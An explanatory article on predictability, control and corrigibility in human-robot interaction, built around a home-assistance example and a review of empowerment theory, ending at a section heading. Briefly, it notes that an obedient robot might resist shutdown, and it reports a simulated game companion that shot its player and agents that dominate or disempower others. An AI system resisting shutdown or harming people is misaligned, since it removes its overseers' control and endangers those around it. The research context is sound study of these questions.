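# Predictable robot behaviour and human control in human-robot interaction

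## What predictability, control, obedience and corrigibility mean

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work, move and communicate around one another. A recurring question in the field is how predictable a robot should be, and what a person gains from it. Predictability makes a robot safer and more comfortable to be around. Less obviously, a robot that responds consistently to a person's actions gives that person another way to act, much as a light switch does. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani made this argument in 2017 using information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty, and Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham reworked it around human goals in 2025 and 2026. The argument depends on several ordinary words that have different senses in robotics, psychology and AI safety.

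Suppose Marta, who is unsteady on her feet, has a one-armed wheeled robot that carries things, puts dishes away and vacuums the hall. *Predictability* is how well she can foresee what the robot will do, given the situation and what she does. If she points at a cup and knows the robot will bring it to her chair, its behaviour is highly predictable to her, but her grandson, on his first visit, may not know what pointing does. *Responsiveness* is the extent to which the robot's behaviour depends on what she does. *Legibility* is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the robot's goal from its movement, for instance whether its arm is reaching for the cup or for the glasses beside it.

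*Control* is Marta's ability to bring about different outcomes by choosing different actions. If she points at the cup, the robot brings her tea. If she points at the shelf, it brings her a book, and if she raises her palm, it leaves both where they are. *Perceived control* is how much control she believes or feels she has, which can differ from how much she actually has. If the robot's remote has a "hurry" button that does nothing, and the robot speeds up by itself whenever the hall is clear, Marta may well come to think the button works.

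*Obedience* is doing what a person orders. A robot that puts the kettle on when Marta tells it to is obedient, even if she couldn't have predicted which kettle it would use or when. *Compliance* also includes acting in line with her signals or wishes, as when the robot slows down because she flinched. (Researchers also use the word for people doing what a robot asks.) *Corrigibility*, a term from AI safety, is a system's disposition to let the people responsible for it stop, correct or change it. If Marta's daughter, who set the robot up, switches it off halfway through an errand or adds a rule that keeps it away from the stove, a corrigible robot does not hinder her. It could still refuse some of Marta's everyday orders, and a robot that carried out every order might resist being switched off before it had finished one.

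### Repeatability, foresight, legibility and explanation

Engineers sometimes call a machine predictable when they mean that it is repeatable, that is, the same input produces the same output. An engineer can test this without any users, and it does not guarantee that Marta can foresee what her robot will do. The robot may be programmed to halt at a reflection on the floor that she cannot see from her chair, so its halts seem random to her. In *Do You See What I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) asked 155 participants to predict a robot's behaviour from what it could perceive, and found that people have difficulty keeping track of what the robot could perceive. In *I See What You Did There*, Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues used videos to study the effect of seeing the cause of a robot's reaction. Seeing the cause affected how competent the robot seemed, partly by affecting how unpredictable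 it seemed. They also distinguished between whether people can predict the robot's actions and whether they describe the robot as predictable, which a questionnaire can easily confuse.

Foresight does not require exact repetition either. *Quantity or quality* (Sobol-Shikler, Parmet and Edan, 2010) studied people who steered a remote robot with the spoken command "forward". The robot could either travel the same distance each time or follow the same rule each time, such as driving on until it reached a junction or an obstacle. Users preferred the movement that adapted to the surroundings. Preference does not measure foresight, and users did not always notice the differences, but the result fits everyday use. Marta, for example, does not mind whether the robot stops 40 or 55 centimetres from her chair, as long as it is within reach.

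A robot can be harder to predict when the rule it follows keeps changing. *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes an experiment with a small robot on a table that either kept adapting its behaviour or reacted in a fixed way. Some participants preferred the fixed version for its stable, predictable pattern. That version also went near the open edge of the table less often, so people may simply have found it easier to keep from falling off.

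Researchers who write planning software for robots have tried to define "predictable to an observer" exactly, and have split it into separate properties. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define two of these for an observer who knows the goal. A plan is *explicable* if it is close to what the observer expects, and *predictable* if the part already seen leaves few ways to complete it. A plan can have either property without the other. If two equally short routes lead from the kitchen to Marta's chair, both are explicable to her, but she cannot predict which one the robot will take. A plan that starts with the robot backing into a side passage with a single exit is predictable from then on, even though the detour makes no sense to her.

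Both properties depend on what the observer believes about the robot, which a designer seldom knows. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes collecting the motions that a given person would choose or endorse for a task, and treating them as evidence of what that person would find predictable. This is more realistic than assuming that people have a cost function in mind, but it conflates endorsement with expectation. Marta might endorse a path that stays well away from the cat and still expect, from experience, that the robot will pass close to it.

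These definitions also do not fully address control, because the observer in them only watches. Marta also acts, so she needs to predict what the robot will do if she points, speaks or stays still.

Legibility concerns the reverse inference, from the movement to the goal. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* (2014), a plain-language account of work by Anca Dragan and colleagues, gives the example of a robot hand reaching for a green object next to a red one. Anyone who knew the target would predict a straight reach, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either object. A path that bends away from the red object reveals the target sooner but departs from the expected motion. The account compares this to the way people scrawl private notes but take more trouble over a letter that somebody else has to read. Dragan and colleagues modelled both predictability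 and legibility mathematically so that a robot can optimise them.

If the robot has left the tea in the hall and its screen afterwards reads "floor wet", Marta understands what happened. The explanation helps her predict what the robot will do only if she can draw a rule from it that holds the next time, so it must correctly describe the mechanism behind the behaviour. Some of the planning systems that Chakraborti and colleagues survey use explanations to make the robot predictable, correcting the observer's belief when no workable plan fits it.

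### Prediction without control

A person can predict a robot's behaviour without being able to control it. If a robot vacuums the hall at nine each morning whatever Marta says or does, she can foresee its behaviour perfectly and arrange to be elsewhere, but she cannot steer it. She also lacks control over a robot that reacts to every sound she makes in ways she cannot guess. Her actions affect its behaviour, but she cannot tell which action will get her what she wants.

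Psychologists have built tasks that vary control while keeping predictability constant. In *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* (Raab, Foord and colleagues, 2022), 90 people aged 8 to 25 flew between three islands in coloured planes. One pilot flew to a destination set by the colour of the plane the participant chose, and the other followed a set route regardless of the choice. Participants knew both rules but not which pilot was flying, and the pilots swapped without warning eleven times over 360 trials. Each pilot followed their rule 90 per cent of the time in some parts of the task and 80 per cent in others, so the two were equally predictable, but only the first gave participants control.

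The study models the difference between predictability and control by comparing two forecasts. A "spectator" predicts the next state *s′* from the present state *s* alone, with probability *P*(*s′*|*s*). An "actor" also uses the person's action *a*, with probability *P*(*s′*|*s*, *a*). If knowing the action does not improve the forecast, the person has no control, however good the forecast is.

Participants made more accurate predictions when they had control, and they needed stronger evidence to accept that their choices made no difference. Raab and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards believing in control. On each trial, one of the two planes on offer went to the same island under either pilot, so choosing it did not help participants find out who was flying. Similarly, Marta can't learn whether the robot responds to her if she only says "come here" when it is already on its way.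 To find out, she has to say something else, or keep quiet, and watch what it does.

Control also comes in degrees. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, measured it by how much the available actions differ in their outcomes. Their 24 participants chose between "rooms", each with two slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. A machine gave the three colours with probabilities of either 0.7, 0.3 and 0, or 0, 0.3 and 0.7, so the uncertainty about the result of every pull was 0.88 bits. In some rooms both machines had the same odds, and the divergence between them was zero. In others the odds were reversed, and the divergence was 0.7 bits. Players could make a colour more likely by choosing a machine only in the rooms with reversed odds, although single pulls were equally predictable in all rooms.

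When expected winnings were also equal, participants preferred the rooms where their choice mattered. Those rooms also offered a greater variety of tokens, which could have explained their preference, so Mistry and Liljeholm ran a second experiment in which a computer sometimes made the choice. The measure compares two actions, while the theory of empowerment uses a quantity called channel capacity to do something similar for all of a person's possible actions at once.

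A person's control also depends on what happens when they do nothing. *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* describes an older experiment by Shanks and Dickinson in which pressing a button produced an outcome with probability 0.85 for every group. The groups differed in how often the outcome came without a press, and people's ratings of their control changed accordingly, though the number of trials was very small by current standards. If a robot brings Marta tea at four whether or not she calls, then calling at four gives her no control over the tea.

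Ratings of this kind measure perceived control, which can differ from the objective facts, as *Internality and the internalisation of failure* points out. Predictability makes the difference harder to notice. *Context-specific allocation of attentional control in anxiety and uncontrollability* cites earlier findings that unpredictable surroundings lower people's sense of control over the results of their actions. If so, Marta could feel more in charge of a robot just because it behaves more regularly, even if she can't change anything it does. *Sense of control buffers against stress* lists predictability among the confounds that future experiments still have to separate from control.

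### Observability, predictability and directability

Engineers who design automation for teams made a similar distinction through practical work. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue that people who work together need an agreement to cooperate, enough shared knowledge, and the ability both to predict and to direct one another, and that software and robots must meet versions of the same requirements. They also warn that the more a system adjusts to its operator's working style, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust in return, because the system's changes are confusing.

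*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out three requirements for a designer. Observability means that others can see the robot's relevant status and what it knows about the task and the surroundings. Predictability means that others can reasonably rely on the robot's actions when planning their own, and the definition deliberately includes legibility. Directability means that others can influence what the robot does, whether by a command or just a warning. All three apply in both directions, since the robot must also be able to read and anticipate the person. The aim is to have enough of each for the task, because too much information can be as much of a problem as too little.

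A case from the same article illustrates what each requirement adds. A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition entered a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. One task was to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful attempt as a script and had the robot play it back. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator could not check it during playback either.

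The team then had the script run step by step and displayed each movement in advance, so the operator could see what was happening and what would happen next. But if a step was going to go wrong, the operator could only abort and write a new script. In the last version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. During the competition, the operator made an average of seven corrections per run. Of 50 scripts, 8 failed at their task, and the team recovered from all 8.

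The team won with 52 points out of a possible 60, against 39 for the runner-up. The win is weak evidence for the method, since Johnson and colleagues are reporting on their own system and the team had also put a great deal of work into reliable walking. The order in which the scripts failed is more informative. Advance display let the operator foresee a mistake, but without a way to intervene, the operator could only watch it happen. With a way to intervene but no preview, the operator would have had to correct the robot without knowing what it was about to do, and with at least half a second of delay.

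Directability is whether people can effectively influence a system during a task. It is close to control but does not amount to corrigibility. Klein and colleagues describe one means of influence, "policies" that limit what an agent may do, and count it as an advantage that these work without the agent's cooperation. Corrigibility is whether the system, left to its own decisions, would cooperate with a correction or look for a way around it, a question that hardly arises for a machine that replays scripts.

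The three requirements are still in use. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes an operator interface based on them, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) restates them for current robots.

### Four kinds of evidence

Theory can show how a given pattern of robot behaviour affects a person's options under stated assumptions, but not whether real robots and people satisfy those assumptions. Experiments with people can show whether changing a robot's behaviour helps participants predict it better, feel more in control or achieve more. Observation of robots in use, including surveys and accident reports, can show which problems arise outside the laboratory, but seldom their causes. Benchmark tests can show how often a robot completes a set task and how its behaviour shifts when the instruction or the scene changes.

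A benchmark success rate does not measure the user's control, though people can easily read it that way. *Physical AI* recommends that evaluators distinguish the robot's competence from that of the human-robot team, and identify gains that come from people changing their own behaviour. If Marta has learned to move the cat's bowl before she calls for tea, her habit accounts for some of the robot's reliability.

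## Theory: how reliable responses add to what a person can do

### Replacing Asimov's laws with measurable quantities

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics first appeared in a short story in 1942. They forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The robot must also obey human orders unless doing so would lead to such harm, and it must protect its own existence as long as this does not conflict with the other two laws. Asimov later remarked that the laws were not particularly new, since people expect any tool to be safe, to do what they use it for and to last.

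Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, share these aims but doubt that anyone can build them into a robot as rules stated in language. To avoid harm, a robot would have to know what harm is, but its sensors give it a very different picture of the world from a person's. Even a robot that understood language as well as people do would face the ambiguity of the word "harm", whose meaning lawyers still debate. The law of obedience would be even harder to implement, because the robot would have to interpret any order that anyone might give it.

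Salge and Polani therefore look for quantities that a robot can calculate, without using language, from a model of what actions lead to. They want these to guide the robot in situations nobody planned for and to help it choose between equally good ways of doing its job. They also want something less crude than a kill switch, because cutting the robot's power while Marta is leaning on it to get out of her chair could make her fall. They present the quantities as a way to capture the intuitions behind the laws, not as a complete account of how a robot ought to behave.

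### Empowerment as channel capacity

The central quantity is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They modelled an agent's surroundings as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and what it later senses as the output. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that channel could carry.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, build the definition from standard information theory. Let *A* be the action and *S* what the agent senses afterwards. The entropy *H*(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*) measures, in bits, how uncertain *S* is to someone who does not know the action. The conditional entropy *H*(*S*|*A*) measures how much uncertainty remains for someone who does. The difference between them is the mutual information:

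*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)

This resembles the comparison between the "spectator" and the "actor" in the experiment with the two pilots, expressed in bits. Its value depends on how often the agent takes each action, so empowerment uses whichever mix of actions makes it largest:

Empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), taken over all distributions *p*(*a*)

The first term is high only if the agent's choices can lead to varied results, and the second is low only if each choice has a predictable result, so empowerment requires both variety and predictability.

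If every action has one certain result, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can step in four directions or stay put in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. Over five steps it has 3,125 possible sequences of actions, but many end in the same cell. Empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped spots, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the most open ones, where it can reach 46.

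Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does so. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff but has no intention of jumping. The measure leaves out effects that the agent cannot sense. A switch by Marta's chair for a lamp in the cellar would add nothing to her empowerment if she could not find out whether the lamp was on.

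To act on this measure, a machine predicts the state each available action would lead to, calculates the empowerment in that state, and takes the action with the highest value.

### Robot, human and transfer empowerment

When a person and a robot share a room, several channels can be measured. *Robot empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from the robot's actions to its own sensors. A robot that is broken, stuck or switched off has none, so a robot that maximises this quantity tends to keep itself working, roughly as Asimov's third law requires. Salge and Polani describe a physical robot, built by Leu and colleagues in 2013, that used a fixed routine to follow a person and a map of its own empowerment to keep away from walls and narrow gaps. In their own simulations, the robot's empowerment fell near a person, because the person could trigger its safety stop or disturb the results of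 its actions in ways it could not predict. A robot that considered only its own empowerment would therefore probably drift away from people over time.

*Human empowerment* is the capacity from the person's actions to the person's sensors. The robot calculates it on the person's behalf and acts to keep it high, which corresponds loosely to Asimov's first law. In one simulation, a laser beam blocked the person's way but could not hurt the robot. When the person stood near the beam, human empowerment was highest if the robot stood in the beam and blocked it, and low if the robot was right beside the person and in the way. In the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge contrasted this approach with an Asimov story in which, as he recalled it, the robots end up putting all humans in safe containers. People in those containers would have hardly any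 empowerment.

*Transfer empowerment* is the capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors, here from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. Salge and Polani added it partly because the other two quantities give the robot no reason to stay available. A robot that maximises it tries to stay where the person can affect it, which they call "operational proximity". The robot need not be physically close. Marta's robot is operationally close if it can see her wave from the far end of the hall, but not if it is behind her chair with its camera facing the wall. They propose transfer empowerment as a substitute for some aspects of the second law, but do not claim that it amounts to obedience.

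### Two routes from a person's action to the robot's sensors

Marta's physical actions can directly change what the robot's sensors register, whatever the robot would otherwise have done. She can push the robot, shut a door in front of it, or walk so close that its safety stop cuts in.

Her actions can also affect the robot's sensors through the robot's own reaction. When she raises her palm, the camera detects it, the robot brakes, and its position sensor then shows that it has stopped. The information that reaches the position sensor this way depends on the rule that links what the robot sees to what it does. If the robot always brakes when it sees a raised palm, its final position shows whether she raised her palm. If it brakes only sometimes, for reasons unrelated to her, part of that information is lost. A consistent reaction therefore raises transfer empowerment. Salge and Polani conclude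 that a robot that can adjust its own reactions and tries to maximise it has an incentive to react reliably.

The calculation does not depend on which reaction goes with which action. Marta's raised palm might stop the robot or make it fetch her glasses, and a robot that always did the opposite of what she signalled would score as well as one that obeyed. If the link is consistent, she can discover it by trial and use it on purpose. Salge and Polani call such actions "proto-gestures". For example, Marta might notice that the robot backs away whenever she leans forward, and then lean forward whenever she wants more room. Salge and Polani admit that this is much more limited than giving spoken orders, but they expect people could learn a small command language this way.

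The same reasoning explains why Salge and Polani prefer to measure transfer empowerment from the person to the robot. Measuring it from the robot to the person would also keep the two together, but any influence that passes through a reaction would then depend on how the person reacts. The robot cannot redesign Marta's reactions, and they think she should not have to become more predictable for its benefit.

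### A worked example

Suppose Marta's robot is waiting in the hall and she can raise either her left or her right hand. The robot then rolls left or right. If she uses both signals equally often, the mutual information depends on how the robot responds:

| How the robot responds | *H*(*S*): variety of its moves | *H*(*S*\|*A*): uncertainty left once she has signalled | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
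| Always as signalled | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong 1 time in 100 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Wrong 1 time in 10 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Wrong 1 time in 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| At random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always left, whatever the signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value for an error rate of 10 per cent is 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.53. In the first five cases, using the two signals equally often gives the maximum because the robot treats left and right alike. In the last case, the mix of signals makes no difference.

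The robot that always goes left and the one that vacuums at nine whatever Marta does both have zero capacity, because she can predict their behaviour but can't change it. Capacity also falls quickly as errors increase, so a robot that responds correctly nine times out of ten has only about half the capacity of a fully reliable one.

Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit information reliably over many uses of the channel, so a capacity of 0.53 bits does not mean that Marta has half a choice. She can make her signal more reliable by repeating it. If she signals three times and the robot goes with the majority, the error rate drops from 10 to 2.8 per cent, but she has used three signals to make one choice.

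The robot can also add to what she can do without it. Suppose she can go to the kitchen, the window or the bedroom, or stay in her chair. She can tell these four outcomes apart, so her empowerment is 2 bits. Now add a robot that reliably goes to a different place for each of four spoken words, and suppose she can see where it has gone. If she can combine any word with any move, there are 4 × 4 = 16 distinguishable outcomes, and her empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the robot ignores her, her empowerment is 2 bits again. If it goes to a wrong place one time in ten, with each wrong place equally likely, her empowerment is about 3.4 bits.

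The doubling from 2 to 4 bits depends on the signals being independent of her own moves. If she had to signal by hand, and needed both hands for her walking frame, she could only move or signal at any one time. That would leave at most eight outcomes, or 3 bits.

A robot that only copied her would add no outcomes in this example. If it went to the kitchen whenever she did, she would control its position, and transfer empowerment would be 2 bits. But she would still have only four combined outcomes to choose from, because she could not send the robot anywhere without going there herself. Over several steps, she might regain some freedom by taking different paths to the same place. Salge and colleagues make a similar point about an agent in a grid with a pushable box. Paths that end in the same cell can leave the box in different positions, which raises the agent's empowerment near the box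 if the agent can sense the box's position.

### What the simulations showed

Salge and Polani simulated a person and a robot on a flat surface with obstacles to show how transfer empowerment varies across a room. The robot shut down whenever it was within a fixed distance of the person. For each place the robot might be, they calculated how much the person could influence the position the robot sensed for itself. This influence was slightly higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance. In that ring, the person influences the robot by the direct route through the world, stopping it by stepping towards it or letting it carry on by stepping away. Further out, the person's next few steps make no difference to the robot.

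For the route through the robot's reaction, they had the robot move in the same direction as the person whenever it had a direct line of sight to the person. Transfer empowerment was comparatively high wherever the robot could see the person and was not shut down. It was highest when the robot was some distance from the person, which supports the idea that influence does not require physical closeness.

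Salge and Polani programmed this mirroring into the simulated robot, which did not calculate that it should respond consistently. Their map compares positions under that fixed rule, not consistent reactions with inconsistent ones. The case for responding consistently rests on the mathematics and the argument about the two routes.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) had earlier tested a combination of these quantities in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, using a simple dungeon game in which a player and a computer-controlled companion moved through rooms and fought enemies. The companion considered action sequences two turns long and maximised a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (0.5), its own empowerment (0.2) and transfer empowerment (0.3).

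In one scenario, the player walked from one room to another through a narrow corridor. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would stay near the middle of the room, because a corridor leaves it few ways to move. With transfer empowerment added, the companion followed the player through. However, transfer empowerment in this game was measured from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, the direction that Salge and Polani later advised against. The scenario therefore shows that transfer empowerment can keep a companion nearby, but it does not test the claim about reliable responses.

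The companion also behaved in ways its designers had not expected. It kept away from the player because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this with a "trust" assumption, under which the companion disregarded player actions that would reduce its own empowerment to zero. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the companion also occasionally shot the player. A player with ten health points could lose most of them and still act as before, so over a few turns the damage did not change the calculation. The designers dealt with this by making a character's actions less reliable as its health declined.

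These episodes matter for the claim about predictability because a companion that works out its behaviour from empowerment may be hard for the player to foresee, particularly if the player does not know how it models them. Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledge that the method might lead to surprising behaviour, and suggest fixing the behaviour in advance or adding explicit constraints where predictability is essential. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes game characters that use the same calculation to minimise another agent's empowerment, which makes them opponents instead of companions.

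None of the simulations from 2016 and 2017 was tested with human participants. Guckelsberger and colleagues judged the companion by watching it in scenarios they had designed, and left the experience of human players to future work. In the abstract of a later thesis, published by GAIG (2020), a game AI research group at Queen Mary University of London, Guckelsberger describes the companion and adversary studies as qualitative and observational. The closest human evidence that Salge and Polani cite is a 2013 study of manual control by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. The study supports the link between empowerment and experience, but provides little evidence on whether people can learn to steer a robot through its reactions.

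### Capacity assumes that the person knows the mapping

The capacity calculation assumes that the sender uses the channel as well as possible. Marta can do this only if she knows which signal leads to which response. Suppose the robot goes the way she points when its tray is empty and the opposite way when its tray is full. If she can see the tray, she has 1 bit of control. If she cannot, and the tray is full half the time, the robot's direction looks random to her and she has none. If she correctly guesses the tray's state nine times out of ten, she has 0.53 bits, the same as with a robot that errs 10 per cent of the time.

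Repeatability alone does not give a user control, because average empowerment can also depend on how well an agent can identify the current state of the world. Salge and colleagues state the general result that average empowerment is highest for an agent that can identify every relevant state, lower or equal for one that can identify only a rough context, and lower or equal again for one that knows nothing about the current state.

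Salge and Polani answer that people can learn a consistent mapping. They also note that a robot with a poorly trained model is uncertain about what actions lead to, which lowers the empowerment it calculates just as real randomness does. The robot may therefore undervalue interactions with people until it has learned how they behave, and Salge and Polani suggest that such robots would need something like the socialisation of young animals.

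This only partly answers the objection. A robot that calculates Marta's influence uses its own model, which may include responses she has never discovered. It might calculate that she has 4 bits of influence on the day it arrives, before she has learned any word that moves it. Capacity also doesn't depend on how long a mapping takes to learn, so four words that name the four places have the same capacity as four nonsense syllables, though the words are easier to learn.

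### Actions fixed in advance

Researchers usually calculate empowerment for "open-loop" sequences, in which the agent chooses all its actions at the start and does not react along the way. People rarely use robots like this. If Marta points left and the robot rolls right, she points again. If the robot errs one time in ten, a single signal sends it to the intended place 90 per cent of the time. If she can watch it and repeat the signal once after a mistake, the figure rises to 99 per cent.

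In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that allowing for feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would greatly increase computation, though they also reported an example by Capdepuy in which feedback increased empowerment. By 2017, Salge and Polani considered feedback more important. They acknowledged that they had not modelled "true multi-agent empowerment", because action sequences fixed at the outset cannot include moment-to-moment reactions to another agent. Such reactions had greatly raised transfer empowerment in their own simulation, so they called for a version of the measure that includes them.

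Capdepuy defined such a version mathematically by replacing mutual information with *directed information*, which adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, given what the agent has already observed. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Abel, Bowling and colleagues extended this to any chosen stretches of time. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) applies their definitions to a single agent in one specific environment.

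*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends empowerment to several agents while keeping the action sequences fixed. It treats other agents' actions as noise that reduces each agent's influence over its own future. This makes the calculation manageable for groups of more than a hundred simulated agents. But Salge and Polani argue that a robot's reaction extends the person's influence. A method that counts the robot's chosen actions as noise cannot represent this.

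### The choice of sensors and time horizon

The result also depends on which sensor readings the designer includes. In Salge and Polani's simulation, the person and the robot each sensed only their own position. If both could sense everything in the room, human empowerment and transfer empowerment would be identical. Salge and Polani keep the two separate so that designers can prioritise human empowerment, because they expect one bit of it to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment.

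They acknowledge that choosing sensors amounts to deciding which differences matter. A robot whose model of Marta includes only her position will protect her ability to move about but not her ability to turn down the radio. They therefore advise designers to include the sensors associated with abilities worth preserving. This is reasonable, but it brings back some of the human judgement that the formal measure was supposed to make unnecessary. Even with well-chosen sensors, empowerment counts all distinguishable outcomes equally, whether or not the person wants any of them, which is one reason Heitzig and Potham base their measure of power on goals.

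Empowerment can also fail to distinguish between positions if the time horizon, the number of steps ahead the calculation covers, is too short or too long. Over a single step, an agent in a cell whose walls are one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. Salge and colleagues point out that with 100 steps, an agent could reach every cell of their maze from every other, so all positions would look equally good. A short horizon was also a problem for the game companion, which protected the player only when its horizon was greater than the player's remaining health, until the designers changed how health worked.

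Salge and Polani call the horizon a critical limitation and regard the method as best suited to avoiding immediate obstruction and interference. They see no obstacle in principle to longer horizons, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially. An agent with five actions has 25 sequences over two steps and nearly ten million over ten. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) addresses this problem in games by using a search method to approximate the calculation. Salge said the amount of computation required was the main reason he and his colleagues had not yet run the combined human and robot version on a physical robot.

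### Control as a limited resource

Salge and Polani noticed that the robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same ring where the person's influence over the robot rises. Near the shutdown distance, the person gains control over the robot's position as the robot loses it. They write that if one agent has full control of a shared variable, the other has none. They take this as a further reason to measure transfer empowerment from the person to the robot, since measuring it from the robot to the person would reward a robot for taking control away from people.

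Abel and colleagues reached a related, more general result. They define an agent's *plasticity* as how much its observations influence its actions, which is close to responsiveness. When two agents interact only with each other, the empowerment of one equals the plasticity of the other. Marta's influence over the robot would then equal the robot's responsiveness to her. They also prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period has an upper limit, which depends on the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. Below this limit, both agents can have some influence. The trade-off applies only within a given period, so a robot could take instructions at one moment and act on its surroundings at the next.

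A robot with no control over anything would be useless to Marta, however well it responded. Salge and Polani therefore have to balance the three quantities, and they reject a strict order of priority. If human empowerment always came first, even a negligible gain would outweigh everything else. They give the example of choosing between scratching one person and letting every robot on earth be destroyed. Most people would accept the scratch. In the game, when enemies threatened both characters but would only injure the player, the companion saved itself first and then rescued the player. When the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself instead.

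Salge and Polani conjecture that the robot would not need separate weights if it could maximise human empowerment over a long enough period. It would then keep itself working and respond to its user, since both would give the user more options later. The conjecture is hard to test because long horizons require a lot of computation.

How control is divided may also depend on how evenly matched the agents are. Shah and colleagues simulated two mechanically connected agents that each maximised their own empowerment. The agents cooperated when they had similar strength, but when one was stronger, it came to dominate the other.

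A robot in a home or hospital affects bystanders as well as its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which an assistant could move boxes on a grid to help a user while a bystander pursued other goals. The assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The users and bystanders were programs with fixed behaviour, so these percentages do not indicate how often this would happen among people. It could still happen in an ordinary home. If Marta's robot waits in a narrow hall because it can see her signals from there, her grandson may not be able to get past it.

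## Theory: why a robot that protects human power would make commitments

### What channel capacity leaves out

Channel capacity, the quantity behind Salge and Polani's argument, includes responses that Marta has not yet discovered. It also does not account for her mistakes. If her robot has one button for tea and one for her glasses, she has 1 bit of influence even if she often hits the wrong one because her hand shakes.

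In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and independent researcher Ram Potham object that channel capacity ignores human error and people's beliefs about the robot, and that it has no clear interpretation in terms of goals. They instead understand power as the ability to attain a wide range of goals, an idea inspired by the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare.

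Their robot needs a list of goals Marta might have and a model of how she would act if she had each of them. Unlike the robots in assistance games, which learn what a person wants, it does not try to work out which goal she has at the moment.

### Goal-based power

A goal, in this theory, is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Marta has her tea. For each goal *g* and present state *s*, the robot estimates how well she could attain the goal:

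*C*(*s*, *g*) = 1 if *s* already fulfils *g*; otherwise γ × the expected value of *C* at the next step

If the process ends without reaching the goal, *C* is 0. The discount factor γ is below 1, so *C* is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. With γ = 0.99, if tea is certain to arrive in ten steps, *C* is 0.90. The expected value depends on what the robot will do and on how Marta behaves when she wants *g*, including her mistakes.

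Her power is then a sum over all her possible goals:

Power = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1

If she can attain any of *k* goals with certainty and without delay, her power is log₂ *k* bits, the same as her channel capacity.

Heitzig and Potham derive the sum and the logarithm from axioms, conditions they think any such measure should meet. For example, adding a goal that Marta can never reach should not change her power, and her power in two unrelated situations should add up. Another axiom, meant to reward reliability, is that moving some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase her power. This requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1. With ζ = 2, two certain goals contribute 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum, while four goals that each have a 50 per cent chance contribute 4 × 0.25 = 1 in total.

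They suggest 2 as the natural exponent, mainly for symmetry. A person who can choose freely among *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits, and with this exponent, a person for whom chance picks one of the *k* outcomes has minus log₂ *k* bits. This symmetry is not evidence of how much people value reliability.

The difference from channel capacity shows up in the earlier example of the robot that rolls left or right when Marta raises a hand. Suppose that her two possible goals are to have it on the left and to have it on the right, that she always signals correctly, and that there is no discounting:

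| How the robot responds | Channel capacity in bits | Goal-based power in bits (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always as signalled | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong 1 time in 10 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Wrong 1 time in 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Always left, whatever the signal | 0 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | −1 |

Capacity is zero in both of the last two cases, but goal-based power is one bit lower with the random robot. Goal-based power is zero bits when one goal is certain and the rest are impossible, and negative when her prospects are too unreliable to match even that.

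### Why the robot would label its buttons

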